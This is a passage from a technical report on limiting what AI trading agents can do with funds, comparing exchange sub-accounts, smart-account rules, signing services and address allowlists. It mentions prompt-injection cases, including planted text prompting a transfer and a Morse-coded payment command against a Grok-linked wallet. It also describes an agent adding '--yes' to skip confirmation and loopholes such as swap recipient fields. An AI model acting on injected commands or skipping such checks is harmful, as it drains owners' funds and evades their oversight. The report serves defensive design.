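Both limits restrict how much the agent trades, which is only loosely related to how much it loses. With $2,000 of orders a day, an agent that loses 1 percent on each trade loses $20 a day, while an agent that spends the $2,000 on something worthless loses all of it and can do so again the next day. A loss budget, which caps the total value an agent may lose over a period, would stop the second agent after one such day but let the first continue for much longer. Coinbase's documentation doesn't describe a loss budget.

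The exception for buying data uses x402, a system that lets software pay for individual web requests. An agent can spend up to 5 USDC (a cryptocurrency designed to stay worth one US dollar) at a time on market data and research. It can pay only providers in a catalogue that Coinbase curates, which includes Glassnode and Nansen. The catalogue works like an address allowlist, except that Coinbase chooses the entries instead of the account owner.

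Each payment is small but irreversible, and the documented cap applies per payment, so a hundred payments could come to $500. Coinbase says that "additional account and spending controls may apply" but does not specify them, and it warns that its servers do not enforce a budget the customer gives the agent in words. The payments come from the customer's ordinary USDC balance. The documentation does not make clear whether restricting an agent to one portfolio would prevent it from using that balance.

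Coinbase advises customers to create a separate portfolio for the agent and fund it with only what they are willing to risk. These portfolios support only spot crypto, meaning the purchase of the cryptocurrency itself, so agents can trade US futures only in the customer's default portfolio. Because futures usually involve leverage, customers can't use a separate portfolio for some of the trades where it would be most useful.

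The app mostly determines whether anyone approves an order before it goes through, according to The Defiant's *Coinbase Opens Deribit-Powered Perpetuals to AI Agents* (2026). EconoTimes' *Coinbase Details Fees and Order Controls for ChatGPT Trading Plugin* (2026) reports that Coinbase's official ChatGPT plugin requires approval for each order, but a separate connection allows automated trading without approval.

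Coinbase tested that more general connection and found that Claude asks for confirmation in the chat, whereas ChatGPT places the order immediately. Claude's confirmation step is useful, but Coinbase doesn't list it among the controls its servers enforce. Coinbase also found that weaker models sometimes ordered the wrong product, such as ether priced in dollars instead of ether priced in USDC. No permission setting would catch that mistake, because the agent was allowed to place either order.

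### Binance, Bybit and Robinhood

Other venues rely more on separate accounts than on order limits. *Binance Creates Operating System for Agents as AI Trading Moves Beyond APIs* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that at least ten retail brokers and platform vendors connected AI agents to live client accounts in the first half of 2026, and that all of them isolated the client's funds.

Binance has two such products. One is Ai Pro, its own trading assistant, which it launched as a test version in March 2026. Ai Pro is built on OpenClaw and uses models including ChatGPT and Claude. When a customer activates it, Binance creates a sub-account and a key that can neither withdraw nor transfer money (Binance, 2026). The customer must then move money into the sub-account by hand. The assistant can trade futures and borrow money to trade with, and the Binance product page doesn't mention any limit on the assistant's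 orders.

Agent OS, which followed in August, lets customers connect outside agents. An agent can move money between wallets in its own sub-account, for example from ordinary trading to futures, but it cannot pull money in from the main account. Customers can also let it view the main account without trading there. An emergency stop disconnects every agent, cancels open orders and closes positions in one step.

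Sources disagree on whether Agent OS customers must approve each order. According to Binance's documentation, the customer confirms every trade and transfer first, but tbreak, a technology site, reported that customers can choose between approving each order and letting the agent run on its own. Both could be true. In Binance's example, the agent restates the order and waits for a yes, so the agent's software, rather than the exchange, may require the confirmation. If so, a thief with the agent's credential could place orders without the customer's approval.

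Agent OS has no built-in loss limit, according to the OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor. Customers can limit their losses only by limiting how much money they put in the sub-account. Binance is also poorly placed to notice when an agent goes wrong. Chepkova reports that Jeff Li, a Binance vice president, told TechCrunch the company "really cannot see the reasoning" behind what a user's agent does.

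Bybit, another large cryptocurrency exchange, introduced AI sub-accounts in May 2026 and uses them by default for any customer who connects an agent. The owner can cap the sub-account's holdings and leverage, and nobody can log in to it manually. The leverage cap is valuable because neither Binance's documentation nor Hyperliquid's approval message provides one for agents. Bybit (2026) lists "disabled withdrawal functions" among the restrictions that account holders set, so the withdrawal ban appears to be a setting, and Bybit doesn't state whether it is on by default. Bybit also promises "zero cross-account movement", so an agent should at least be unable to reach the owner's other accounts.

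Robinhood customers get a notification whenever an agent trades in its dedicated account, and can disconnect the agent at any time. Robinhood (2026) promised at launch that an agent would have access only to the funds in its own account. The agent can trade only with those funds, but it can read all of the customer's accounts. Neither the launch announcement nor the Robinhood support page states that an agent cannot withdraw. The examples of what agents can do don't include withdrawals, so there may be no tool for them, but an owner who wants a guarantee would need to ask Robinhood for one.

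Robinhood gives agents a separate virtual credit card for purchases, with a spending limit that only the customer controls. This keeps purchases out of the trading account, as a small separate wallet would. Customers can also choose to approve every purchase themselves.

The table compares these products with Coinbase's. "Not stated" means that the company's product pages and announcements cited here leave the point open.

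| Product | Can the agent withdraw? | Are its funds separate? | Limits on trading | What it can read | Who bears losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binance Ai Pro | No, its key lacks the right | Yes | Not stated | Its own sub-account; access to the main account not stated | Customer |
| Binance Agent OS | No, the permission doesn't exist | Yes | Only the balance of the sub-account | Its own sub-account, and the main account if the owner allows it | Customer |
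| Bybit AI sub-account | Owner can disable it; default not stated | Yes | Caps on holdings and leverage, set by the owner | Not stated | Not stated |
| Robinhood agentic account | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | All of the customer's accounts | Customer |
| Coinbase for Agents | No, except data payments of up to 5 USDC each | Optional, and for spot crypto only | Optional caps per order and per 24 hours | Portfolios the owner approves | Customer |

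Robinhood leaves losses with the customer, but it promises in its launch announcement that support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did and help resolve disputes. It also disclaims any duty to supervise or audit the agents. A customer whose agent buys the wrong stock may therefore find out what went wrong without getting a refund.

### What a separate account adds

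A sub-account limits losses to the money inside it, because the agent cannot reach any other funds. This limit covers bad trades as well as theft, so it is a useful addition to the ban on withdrawals. The owner can check it by looking at one balance.

The ceiling works only if the agent cannot refill the account. Kraken, another exchange, requires a master account key for any transfer between the master account and a sub-account. An agent with only a sub-account key therefore cannot transfer in more money, but an agent with the master account key might be able to. On Coinbase, an agent with access to two portfolios and permission to transfer could move money between them, so the ceiling is their combined balance.

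Hyperliquid's sub-accounts are weaker for this purpose. They have no private keys of their own, and Hyperliquid's *Nonces and API wallets* explains that an agent wallet can sign for the master account or any of its sub-accounts. Chainstack gives an example in which one agent key places orders for both a master account and a sub-account. Putting $1,000 in a sub-account therefore doesn't limit the agent to that money. An owner who wants a firm limit would do better to open a second master account with its own key and fund it separately.

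Owners can also increase the amount they can lose without noticing. Someone who adds $1,000 each time the agent runs out has put $5,000 at risk after five deposits, although the account never held more than $1,000. Profits left in the account also add to the possible loss. If the agent turns $1,000 into $3,000, it can then lose all $3,000.

A sub-account does not slow losses within the ceiling. Suppose an agent uses its $1,000 to hold $10,000 of bitcoin futures, a leverage of ten. If bitcoin falls by 10 percent, the position loses $1,000, the entire account. Without leverage, the same fall would cost $100. Exchanges usually close such positions before the money runs out, but they may not do so in time if the price falls suddenly. The exchange's rules then determine whether the customer must cover losses beyond the account's balance.

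A sub-account does not prevent withdrawals either. BTSE, a smaller exchange, lets customers withdraw cryptocurrency directly from a sub-account if the sub-account has permission. An agent whose key carried this right could send the sub-account's whole balance to a stranger. Owners therefore need a sub-account to limit how much the agent can reach, along with a separate control on where it can send funds.

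Finally, a separate account doesn't necessarily keep the owner's information private. An attacker who manipulates an agent at Robinhood might learn how much the customer owns across all accounts, and could use those details to impersonate the brokerage. Owners can reduce this risk at Binance by not letting the agent view their main account.

### Who holds the assets

These controls restrict the agent, but the venue still holds the assets and could fail. Hyperliquid is a partial exception because no company keeps the balances in a private ledger. Its customers depend instead on the blockchain's software and the computers that approve withdrawals.

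Some large traders reduce this risk through off-exchange settlement, in which a separate custodian holds their assets while they trade. The trader and the exchange periodically settle what they owe each other. Binance supports this arrangement for certain sub-accounts, which the customer must link to an account with an outside custodian.

For example, suppose a firm has $100,000 with a custodian and its agent makes $3,000 before the next settlement. If the exchange then fails, the firm may lose the $3,000 that the exchange owes it, but the $100,000 should be safe. If the firm had kept everything on the exchange, all $103,000 would have been at risk. How well this protects the firm depends on the contract, especially on what the exchange may claim from the custodian if the two disagree about a trade.

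Off-exchange settlement does not protect the firm from its own agent's trading losses. If the agent loses $3,000, the firm owes the exchange $3,000, and the custodian pays it out of the firm's assets at the next settlement. The firm still needs limits on what the agent can trade and how much it can lose.

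## Trade-only access for wallets on a blockchain

An exchange can ban withdrawals with a single setting because orders and withdrawals reach its servers as different kinds of request. Hyperliquid has the same advantage because orders are built into its blockchain. Ethereum and other general-purpose blockchains have no built-in orders. Exchanges there are programs, called contracts, and the network treats them like any other contract. An owner who wants to limit an agent to trading therefore has to define what counts as a trade.

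### How one function can trade or withdraw

Nearly everything people do with tokens on Ethereum is a call to a contract. A call specifies the contract's address, one of the contract's functions, and a value for each of that function's fields. The USDC contract, for example, records how much USDC everyone holds. To pay someone in USDC, the sender calls that contract's transfer function and fills in a recipient and an amount. To trade USDC for ether, the sender calls an exchange's contract and fills in more fields, and the network runs this call the same way it runs the payment.

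Uniswap, a large exchange of this kind, has a function named exactInputSingle that sells a fixed amount of one token for as much as possible of another. Uniswap's *ISwapRouter* lists its eight fields. Suppose ether costs $4,000 and an agent wants to buy $200 worth with its owner's USDC. It could fill in the fields like this:

| Field | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| tokenIn | The token to sell | USDC |
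| tokenOut | The token to buy | WETH, a token version of ether with the same value |
| fee | The fee level of the pool to trade in | 3000, which means 0.3 percent |
| recipient | The address that receives the purchased tokens | The owner's wallet |
| deadline | When the offer lapses | Ten minutes from now |
| amountIn | How much to sell | 200 USDC |
| amountOutMinimum | The least the agent will accept | 0.0495 WETH |
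| sqrtPriceLimitX96 | How far the trade may push the price | No limit |

The wallet swaps 200 USDC for almost 0.05 WETH. But if the agent enters a stranger's address as the recipient and leaves the other seven fields unchanged, the wallet still gives up 200 USDC and the stranger receives the WETH. The call is now a withdrawal, although it uses the same contract and function.

Exchanges deliberately let traders send the proceeds of a swap to a different address. In May 2026, Uniswap's *Custom Recipient on Trading API* (2026) announced this option for developers who use its trading service. The tokens for sale still come from the original wallet. 0x's *Swap and Send* describes a similar feature in another trading service and suggests using it for gifts, payments from an organisation's treasury and shops that accept any token. These uses are reasonable, but the feature means that permission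 to use an exchange usually includes permission to send tokens to unapproved addresses.

### Writing a trade-only rule

A rule for the agent in this example has to fix the contract, the function, the recipient, the tokens and the amount. Leaving out any of them creates a way to lose money:

| Part of the call | What the rule requires | What the agent could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Uniswap's swap contract | Call the USDC contract and transfer the balance to a stranger |
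| Function | exactInputSingle | Use another function whose fields the rule doesn't check |
| recipient | The owner's wallet | Send the purchased tokens to a stranger |
| tokenIn | USDC | Sell assets the owner wants to keep |
| tokenOut | WETH | Buy a worthless token from an accomplice |
| amountIn | At most 500 USDC per call and 2,000 USDC per day | Trade the entire balance at once |
| Ether sent with the call | None | Send the wallet's ether along with the call |

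The recipient has to match the owner's address exactly. A list of forbidden addresses would not work, because anyone can create a new address for free.

Three calls show how the rule works:

| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| Sell 200 USDC for WETH through exactInputSingle, with the owner's wallet as recipient | Allowed |
| Make the same call with a stranger's address as recipient | Refused, because the recipient doesn't match |
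| Call the USDC contract's transfer function to send 200 USDC to a stranger | Refused, because the contract doesn't match |

This rule only lets the agent buy ether. To let it sell, the owner needs a second rule with the tokens reversed and a separate limit on the amount. The same number won't work for both rules because contracts count tokens in their smallest units. One USDC is a million units, and one WETH is a billion billion. If an owner mistakenly applied a limit of 0.1 WETH to USDC, the agent could sell $100 billion worth.

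The owner also has to grant Uniswap's contract a token allowance so it can take USDC from the wallet. The owner should do this personally, because an agent with the power to grant allowances could give one to a thief. The rule doesn't limit the price, so an agent can set amountOutMinimum to zero and still pass every check, however little WETH it gets.

The choice of function affects how reliably a program can check the rule. Uniswap has a similar function, exactInput, that can trade through several tokens in a row. It packs the whole route into one variable-length field, which a program has to unpack to find out which tokens the agent is trading. Every field of exactInputSingle has a fixed length and position, so an owner who doesn't need the longer routes should allow only that function.

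### Rules in the wallet's own program

An ordinary Ethereum address cannot enforce this rule, because the network accepts any transaction signed with its private key. A smart account runs a program that checks each call before the account makes it, so it can enforce the rule. Algithami writes that standards such as ERC-4337, which defines a common way for smart accounts to work, have "decoupled transaction authorization from key ownership".

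Zodiac Roles is an add-on for smart accounts that can enforce almost exactly the rule above. The owner defines a role, assigns it to the agent's address, and lists the contracts, functions and field values that the role allows. Zodiac gives the example of an organisation that hires an outside treasury manager to trade "in a non-custodial, transparent, and trust-minimized way". The add-on works with any address, so the manager could be an AI agent.

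Gnosis Guild's *Conditions*, part of the add-on's documentation, includes a rule for Balancer, another exchange. The rule allows trades between WETH and DAI, a token meant to stay worth one dollar, in one particular pool. The owner's account must be both the sender and the recipient. This check is so common that the add-on has a ready-made condition for it. The rule doesn't limit the amount, but the owner could add a quota, which the add-on reduces only when a call succeeds.

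An owner can also give an agent a delegation, a signed grant of authority that the agent presents whenever it wants to act. Ethereum's *ERC-7710*, a proposed standard for using delegations, gives AI agents as one use. With MetaMask, a popular Ethereum wallet, a delegated trade works like this:

1. The owner signs a delegation that names the agent's address and sets conditions.
2. The agent sends the delegation, along with the call it wants to make, to a contract known as the delegation manager.
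3. The manager checks that the delegation is valid, and a small separate contract checks each condition.
4. If every check passes, the manager has the owner's account make the call. Otherwise, nothing happens.

The conditions provide all the protection. MetaMask's *Caveat enforcers* warns that a delegation without them has "infinite and unbounded authority".

MetaMask's conditions can require the field at a given position in a call to have a set value, as MetaMask's *Use the function call scope* explains. The first 4 bytes of a call identify the function, and each fixed-length field after that takes up 32 bytes. The recipient is the fourth field of exactInputSingle, so it takes up the 32 bytes after the first 4 + 3 × 32 = 100. The owner can therefore require those 32 bytes to contain the wallet's own address. MetaMask's *Caveats reference* strongly recommends using this method only for fixed-length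 fields, because checking the others is "tedious and error-prone".

A position check requires an exact value, so it cannot enforce a limit such as "at most 500 USDC". But MetaMask has another condition that compares the wallet's balance before and after the call. The owner could require that the wallet's USDC falls by no more than 500 per call and limit the agent to four uses of the delegation, which would cap total spending at 2,000 USDC.

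The owner could also require the wallet's WETH balance to rise by some minimum amount with each call. This would block a swap that paid a stranger, even if the owner had forgotten to fix the recipient. However, the minimum is fixed, so the owner would have to update it as prices change.

Most people will not write conditions about byte positions, so wallets need a simpler way to ask for consent. *ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard way for an app or agent to request permissions from a wallet. The wallet displays the request, and the owner approves or rejects it. The proposal is still a draft.

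MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions (ERC-7715)* gives the example of an app that may spend 10 USDC a day for a month to buy ether. The permission limits how much the app can transfer, but doesn't restrict it to trading. MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions reference* shows that the app's request specifies a token, an amount and a period, and can include a written justification. The owner sees the request before approving it, and can change its terms only if the app allows adjustments. These permissions have no field for the recipient or for the contract the agent may call. The app could therefore send the 10 USDC to anyone each day, and the owner could lose up to 300 USDC over 30 days.

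MetaMask's browser extension does not sign ordinary delegations, which could limit an agent to trading. MetaMask blocks them because people cannot read them, and because an app could request one without conditions and gain access to the whole wallet. This precaution is sensible, but it means that people who use only the extension cannot limit an agent to trading, although they can give it a spending limit.

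Session keys, another common option, can have the same gap. A session key is a temporary key that a smart account accepts within limits the owner approved. Alchemy, which sells wallet software, lists the limits available for its session keys in its guide *Agent wallets* (2026). They can cap how much of a token the key spends, restrict the key to certain contracts or functions, and set an expiry date. None of the listed limits fixes the value of a field, such as the recipient. An agent with a session key restricted to exactInputSingle could therefore still name a stranger as the recipient and withdraw up to the key's cap.

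All of these tools require the owner to trust both the account's program and the software that creates the permission. Under Ethereum's *ERC-7715*, for example, users must trust their wallet software to work correctly. But the owner doesn't have to trust a company to check each trade, because the computers that run the blockchain do that.

The main drawback is that the owner cannot stop an agent instantly. Removing a session key from a smart account requires a transaction, and the agent can keep trading until the network processes it. On Ethereum this usually takes seconds, which is long enough for an agent to place several trades.

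### Rules at a signing service

A company can also sign transactions for the agent, which never holds the private key. The agent sends each proposed transaction to the company's signing service, which signs only those that fit the owner's rules.

According to Alchemy, Turnkey keeps the key in a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer that even the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Turnkey checks the rules inside the same enclave. Cobo divides control of the key among independent parties, so no single party ever has the whole key and they have to cooperate to produce a signature.

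According to Cobo's *Policy engine*, Cobo allows a request, denies it, or holds it until the owner approves. Cobo also tracks spending over periods from one hour to 30 days. When a request exceeds a spending limit, the denial includes which limit applied and when the period resets, so a well-designed agent can wait instead of retrying repeatedly.

When the owner revokes an agent's access, a signing service refuses the agent's next request without waiting for the blockchain. Signing services also work with ordinary addresses, because the network receives only a normal signature.

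For the same reason, the network cannot enforce the owner's rules. If someone steals the key from the service, or gets a signature without the checks, the network will accept a transfer of the whole balance. The owner has to trust the company's software, its staff and the enclave's hardware, or enough of the parties who share the key. The owner may also be unable to move the assets while the service is offline.

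A signing service needs detailed rules to provide trade-only access. Alchemy's simpler product, which lets a coding agent use a wallet from the command line, has a list of actions that the owner can switch on or off. One of them is sending calls to contracts, but the owner can't use the list to limit which contracts the agent calls or who receives the proceeds. An agent with this permission could trade on Uniswap, but could also transfer tokens to a stranger.

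Alchemy recommends using a signing service to cut off agents quickly, with a smart account's rules on the blockchain as a second line of defence. It sells both, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. The combination is still sensible, because the smart account would block payments to unapproved addresses even if somebody broke into the signing service, and the service could stop an agent that was making terrible trades within the account's rules.

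### Rules in the agent's own software

A rule is weakest when it is placed in the software that runs the agent. For example, MetaMask's trading software can ask for confirmation before it opens a position, but MetaMask's *Trade perpetuals* says developers can skip this step by adding "--yes" to a command. This is useful for automated trading, but an agent that writes its own commands can add "--yes" itself.

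Such a check can still catch mistakes, like an extra zero in an amount, but it cannot stop a thief who has copied the agent's key.

| Where the check happens | Whom or what the owner must trust | Does the rule survive theft of the agent's credential? | How quickly can the owner stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart account | The account's program and anyone who can change it | Yes | Once the network processes a transaction |
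| Signing service | The company and its enclave, or the parties who share the key | Yes | At once |
| Agent's own software | The agent's computer and everything installed on it | No | At once if the software still responds, but this doesn't stop a thief |

### MetaMask Agent Wallet

MetaMask Agent Wallet combines a signing service with the owner's approval for unusual transactions. MetaMask says agents can swap tokens, trade futures on Hyperliquid, bet on prediction markets and pay for online services. They can also send tokens to any address and sign raw transactions, so the owner's protection depends on the wallet's settings.

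The owner first chooses who holds the key. In the standard version, MetaMask's servers keep it in a secure enclave. MetaMask's *Architecture* describes this as self-custody, although the owner depends on MetaMask's service for signatures. The owner can instead give the agent's software the recovery phrase of an existing wallet, a list of words from which anyone can reconstruct the wallet's private keys. MetaMask's protective modes don't apply there, so whoever controls the agent's computer could take everything in the wallet.

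Owners of the standard version choose between Guard Mode, which MetaMask recommends for most people, and Beast Mode, which interrupts them less. MetaMask's *Trading modes* compares the two:

| Protection | Guard Mode | Beast Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Scan for malicious transactions | Yes | Yes |
| Lists of approved networks, addresses and token recipients | Yes | No |
| Limit on how much leaves the wallet in 24 hours | Yes | No |
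| Owner must approve malicious transactions and risky contracts | Yes | Yes |
| Owner must approve anything outside the lists | Yes | No |
| Owner must approve a higher 24-hour limit | Yes | No |

Suppose an owner in Guard Mode has approved Uniswap's contract and set a limit of $1,000. The agent asks to swap $200 of USDC for WETH. MetaMask's service simulates the transaction to predict its effects, scans it for threats and compares it with the owner's rules, then signs it. Planted text then leads the agent to request a $200 transfer to a stranger's address. That address isn't approved, so the service asks the owner to approve the request and pauses it until the owner answers.

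The approval request goes to the MetaMask app on the owner's phone or to their email, depending on how they signed in. If the agent can read the owner's email, it might be able to approve its own requests, so the app is safer.

In Beast Mode, the same $200 transfer would go through unless the scan flagged it. The scan looks for signs of fraud, and an ordinary payment to a new address may not show any. An agent in Beast Mode therefore has custody of the wallet for most practical purposes. MetaMask offers to cover losses of up to $10,000 a month on eligible transactions that it judged safe, subject to separate terms, but this doesn't limit what the agent can do.

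Guard Mode comes much closer to trade-only access, but MetaMask's description of the modes doesn't specify whether the list of approved token recipients covers the recipient field inside a swap or only direct transfers. If it covers only direct transfers, an agent could use Uniswap's approved contract to send a stranger tokens up to the 24-hour limit, unless the scan caught it. An owner could test this with a small swap to a second, unapproved address of their own.

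The 24-hour limit also treats trades and withdrawals alike. In an example from MetaMask's *Outflow policy*, an agent swaps 10 USDC for ether and then the ether for DAI. MetaMask counts this as $20 toward the limit, even though the wallet has lost little more than the fees. An agent that buys and sells $500 of ether five times a day would need a limit of $5,000. If the wallet held $5,000, the limit would no longer protect any of it.

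MetaMask doesn't count signed messages toward the limit, such as those for Permit2, a system that lets another program move tokens with the wallet's signature. When it cannot simulate a transaction, it relies on the owner's lists instead. It counts deposits to Hyperliquid but not later orders there, because those orders don't take any more tokens out of the wallet. An agent could probably deposit $100 and lose all of it trading with high leverage, and only the deposit would count toward the limit.

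### TON's agentic wallets

TON, another blockchain, has a simpler arrangement. The owner creates a separate wallet for the agent and puts some money in it, and the agent can use that money without restriction.

In TON's *Agentic wallet contracts*, the agent generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The owner then creates a wallet contract that stores the owner's address and the agent's public key. The agent can then sign any transaction from that wallet. The owner can withdraw the funds, replace the agent's key, or deactivate the agent by setting its key to zero.

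The agent cannot access the owner's main wallet, but according to TON's documentation it has "complete control of the balance" in its own wallet. No rule distinguishes a swap from a transfer, so the agent could send that entire balance to a stranger. TON calls these wallets self-custodial, which is true only in the sense that no company holds the keys.

The owner's only firm protection is to limit how much money the wallet holds. Deactivating the agent after a theft saves any remaining money, but a thief would probably take it all in one transaction. This arrangement may suit an agent that makes small, unpredictable payments, but it is a poor choice for trading a large sum. TON's contracts are also an unaudited developer preview, and its documentation recommends experimenting on the test network, where tokens have no real value.

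### PASS and the origin of assets

The research prototype PASS controls which funds each agent can use by tracking how those funds entered the wallet. In *PASS*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that access rules based on people's roles fit blockchains badly because anyone can send assets to a wallet from outside. They propose letting a user or agent spend an asset only if a record connects that asset to a deposit.

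PASS looks like one ordinary address from the outside. A secure enclave holds its private key and keeps a private ledger that divides the balance among sub-accounts. Suppose an owner deposits 10,000 USDC and wants an agent to use 500:

1. The deposit arrives at the address, and PASS records it in an "Inbox".
2. The owner claims it, and the ledger credits 10,000 USDC to the owner's sub-account.
3. The owner moves 500 USDC to the agent's sub-account. Only the ledger changes, so there is no fee and outsiders don't see it.
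4. When the agent wants to use the money, PASS checks that its sub-account holds enough and that the record traces that amount back to a deposit.
5. PASS places the transaction in an "Outbox", and the enclave signs it and sends it to the blockchain.

In the example, the owner has 9,500 USDC and the agent has 500, so PASS refuses if the agent asks for 600. For each token, the sub-accounts' balances add up to what the address holds on the blockchain, excluding unclaimed deposits. Yu and colleagues used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the wallet's operations keep these totals equal and cannot create money or spend it twice.

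PASS therefore limits how much the agent can spend, but its basic rule doesn't restrict where the money goes. The agent could send its 500 USDC to a stranger, and PASS would accept the transfer as valid. One of PASS's security goals is that anyone entitled to an amount can eventually withdraw it. That suits an employee who receives a salary through PASS, another use that Yu and colleagues propose, but it is the opposite of what an owner wants from a trade-only agent.

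An owner could add a list of permitted destinations, which PASS would check along with the origin of the funds. To allow trading on Uniswap, the owner would still need to restrict each swap to a fixed recipient, because the call would go to Uniswap's contract even if the proceeds went to a thief.

PASS gives finer control over signatures than a spending limit can. It treats the right to sign messages for a particular website as an asset that the owner can give to a sub-account. For example, an agent could be allowed to log in to a market data service but not to sign messages for an exchange or spend tokens.

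These protections depend on the enclave, because an attacker who extracted the private key from it could bypass the ledger. Yu and colleagues' security analysis excludes physical attacks on the hardware and malicious operators with unrestricted access, and their proofs cover the wallet's logic but not the enclave.

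## Lists of approved addresses

An address allowlist limits an account to sending assets to approved addresses. It suits an owner who wants an agent to return money or pay people the owner already knows, both of which a complete ban on withdrawals would prevent.

Letting an agent send money back to its owner can make an account safer, because the agent can lose any profits left in it. If the owner's wallet is on the list, an agent that turns $1,000 into $3,000 can send the $2,000 profit there, where it can no longer trade with it. The agent could also move the whole balance there overnight if the exchange seemed about to fail.

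A list of approved addresses would probably have prevented the losses from Lobstar Wilde's wallet and the Grok-linked wallet, because both recipients were strangers. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) uses both cases as examples and proposes checking agents' payments against limits registered beforehand. The check applies only to the payment, "regardless of how the agent was persuaded", so it would treat an honest mistake the same way as the attack on Grok, in which the attacker hid a payment command in Morse code. That attacker had first widened the wallet's permissions by sending it a membership token, so a list would have helped only if the attacker could not have changed it in the same way.

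### How an exchange checks a withdrawal

On Kraken, the owner first saves an address under a name, such as "btc_2709". Kraken's *Withdraw Funds* shows what a withdrawal request contains. If an agent wants to withdraw 0.725 bitcoin, the check has four steps:

1. The agent's software sends a request that specifies bitcoin, the amount and the name "btc_2709".
2. Kraken checks that the agent's API key carries the right to withdraw.
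3. Kraken looks up the name among the account's saved addresses. If the request also includes an address, Kraken compares it with the saved one and returns an error if they differ.
4. Kraken sends the bitcoin to the saved address, unless the fee exceeds a maximum in the request.

The withdrawal request cannot introduce a new address, because its address field only confirms the saved one. An attacker who manipulates the agent can therefore choose only among the owner's saved entries. A newer version of Kraken's service identifies each entry by a unique code and can hold a withdrawal until someone approves it.

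Kraken also lets owners save an address for one asset on one network, for a whole network, or for a group of related networks. A broad entry saves work, but the agent could pick a network that the recipient doesn't use, and the money might be hard to recover. A narrow entry is safer for an agent that always makes the same kind of transfer.

Binance's list is optional. When it is switched on, the account can withdraw only to listed addresses, and the list can hold up to 200 (Binance, 2020, help page last updated March 2025). Owners can also suspend withdrawals to new entries for 24, 48 or 72 hours, which gives them time to notice an entry they did not add. Most agents need far fewer than 200 entries, and each extra one is another party that could receive the balance.

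Since January 2025, Coinbase has required customers of its exchange to withdraw only to allowlisted addresses if they live where the "travel rule" applies. This rule makes financial firms pass on details of who is sending and receiving a transfer.

### How a wallet checks a transfer

A wallet on a blockchain has a harder job, because a transaction's "to" field often doesn't contain the recipient. Suppose an agent wants to pay a data supplier 50 USDC. The "to" field holds the address of the USDC contract, and the supplier's address is inside the call. A signing service therefore has to look in both places:

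1. The agent's software sends the unsigned transaction to the service.
2. The service reads the "to" field and confirms that the agent may call the USDC contract.
3. It unpacks the call and confirms that the function is a transfer.
4. It compares the recipient inside the call with the owner's list, and the amount with any limit.
5. It signs if everything matches. Otherwise it refuses, or asks the owner.

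If the service doesn't compare the recipient inside a token transfer call with the approved list, the agent can send tokens to anyone. Coinbase sells developers a policy engine that has one rule for the "to" field and another for the contents of the call. Its documentation describes the first as a check on the "recipient address", which is misleading for tokens. In its example of a USDC spending limit, the first rule lists only the USDC contract, and the second caps the amount of each transfer. Neither rule restricts who receives the USDC, although a developer could add a condition on the recipient.

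The order of the rules also matters, because Coinbase applies the first rule that fits a request and ignores the rest. Another of its example policies accepts any transaction of up to 1 ether, then accepts up to 2 ether if the destination is on a list. An agent under that policy could send 1 ether at a time to an unlisted address until the wallet was empty.

Coinbase can also sign a transaction's hash (its fingerprint) on its own, without an address to check. This signature authorises the transaction, so an agent with access to this feature could get around the list. Owners should add a rule that blocks these requests.

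### Recipients, contracts and blocklists

Wallet companies use "allowlist" for both lists of recipients and lists of contracts, which protect against different things. They also offer blocklists, which block only the listed addresses.

| Type of list | What the wallet compares with it | What an agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient allowlist | The address that receives a transfer | Lose money through trades, if other rules let it trade |
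| Contract allowlist | The program the agent calls | Send the proceeds of a swap to a stranger, unless another rule fixes the recipient |
| Blocklist | A recipient or a contract | Pay any address that nobody has listed yet |

A blocklist is mainly useful against known thieves or people under sanctions.

Cobo keeps its recipient and contract lists separate and requires an entry for each blockchain. In its manual, Cobo says that an agent restricted to certain addresses "cannot send funds anywhere else — even if it is compromised". This claim is reasonable for direct transfers under a recipient list but too strong for a contract list. In one of Cobo's examples, an agent makes regular purchases and may call only the swap function of one exchange. If that function has a recipient field, as Uniswap's does, the agent could send the purchased tokens to an unapproved address. Owners also need to fill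 in the address condition, because Cobo allows every destination if it is left empty.

Circle, the company that issues USDC, offers both kinds of list for its agent wallets. The agent has no access to the wallet's key, and Circle rejects requests that break the owner's rules. If the owner sets no limit, the agent can move up to 100 USDC a month.

Circle's recommended setup combines a transfer limit with a contract allowlist on each blockchain the agent uses. It does not include a recipient allowlist, and plain USDC transfers do not need an entry on the contract allowlist. The agent could therefore still send USDC to any address, up to the transfer limit. To prevent this, the owner has to add a recipient allowlist on each blockchain.

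Binance's Agentic Wallet, which is separate from the Binance assistants described earlier, works directly on blockchains and restricts recipients from the start. In *Binance Unveils Keyless AI Wallet For Web3*, Bondarev (2026) reported that it launched in April as an isolated account inside the existing Binance Wallet. According to Binance, the agent can transfer tokens only to addresses that the owner has added to their address book in the Binance app. The agent can read the wallet's security settings but cannot change them.

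The address book applies only to transfers. The agent can still swap tokens, deposit them in lending services and bet on prediction markets, so it can lose money without making a transfer to an unapproved address. Owners can reduce this risk by setting a daily limit and allowing only tokens that Binance has verified.

### Four hard cases

An attacker can create an address that looks like an approved one. An Ethereum address has 40 characters after its "0x" prefix, and many people check only the first and last few. Matching the first four and last four takes about 4.3 billion (16^8) attempts on average, which is feasible on an ordinary graphics card. The attacker then sends the owner a tiny payment from the fake address, so it appears in the wallet's history, and waits for someone to copy it.

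Software that compares all 40 characters is not fooled by a look-alike address. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested 180 payments to look-alike addresses, and every check that used the owner's list of payees caught all of them. The danger is that the owner adds the fake address to the list. A person's confirmation is weaker protection than the list. Binance's example of a confirmation message shows the address as "0x1234...5678". If the real messages shorten addresses this much, an owner could not tell a look-alike from the original.

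An approved contract may forward the money to somebody else, and some payment systems do this by design. Agents often pay merchants through a facilitator, a company that submits the signed payment to the blockchain. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examines signed USDC payments that only one chosen facilitator can submit. It proves that if the merchant has an ordinary address, the signed recipient must be a separate contract, which passes the money on. The wallet then displays that contract as the payee.

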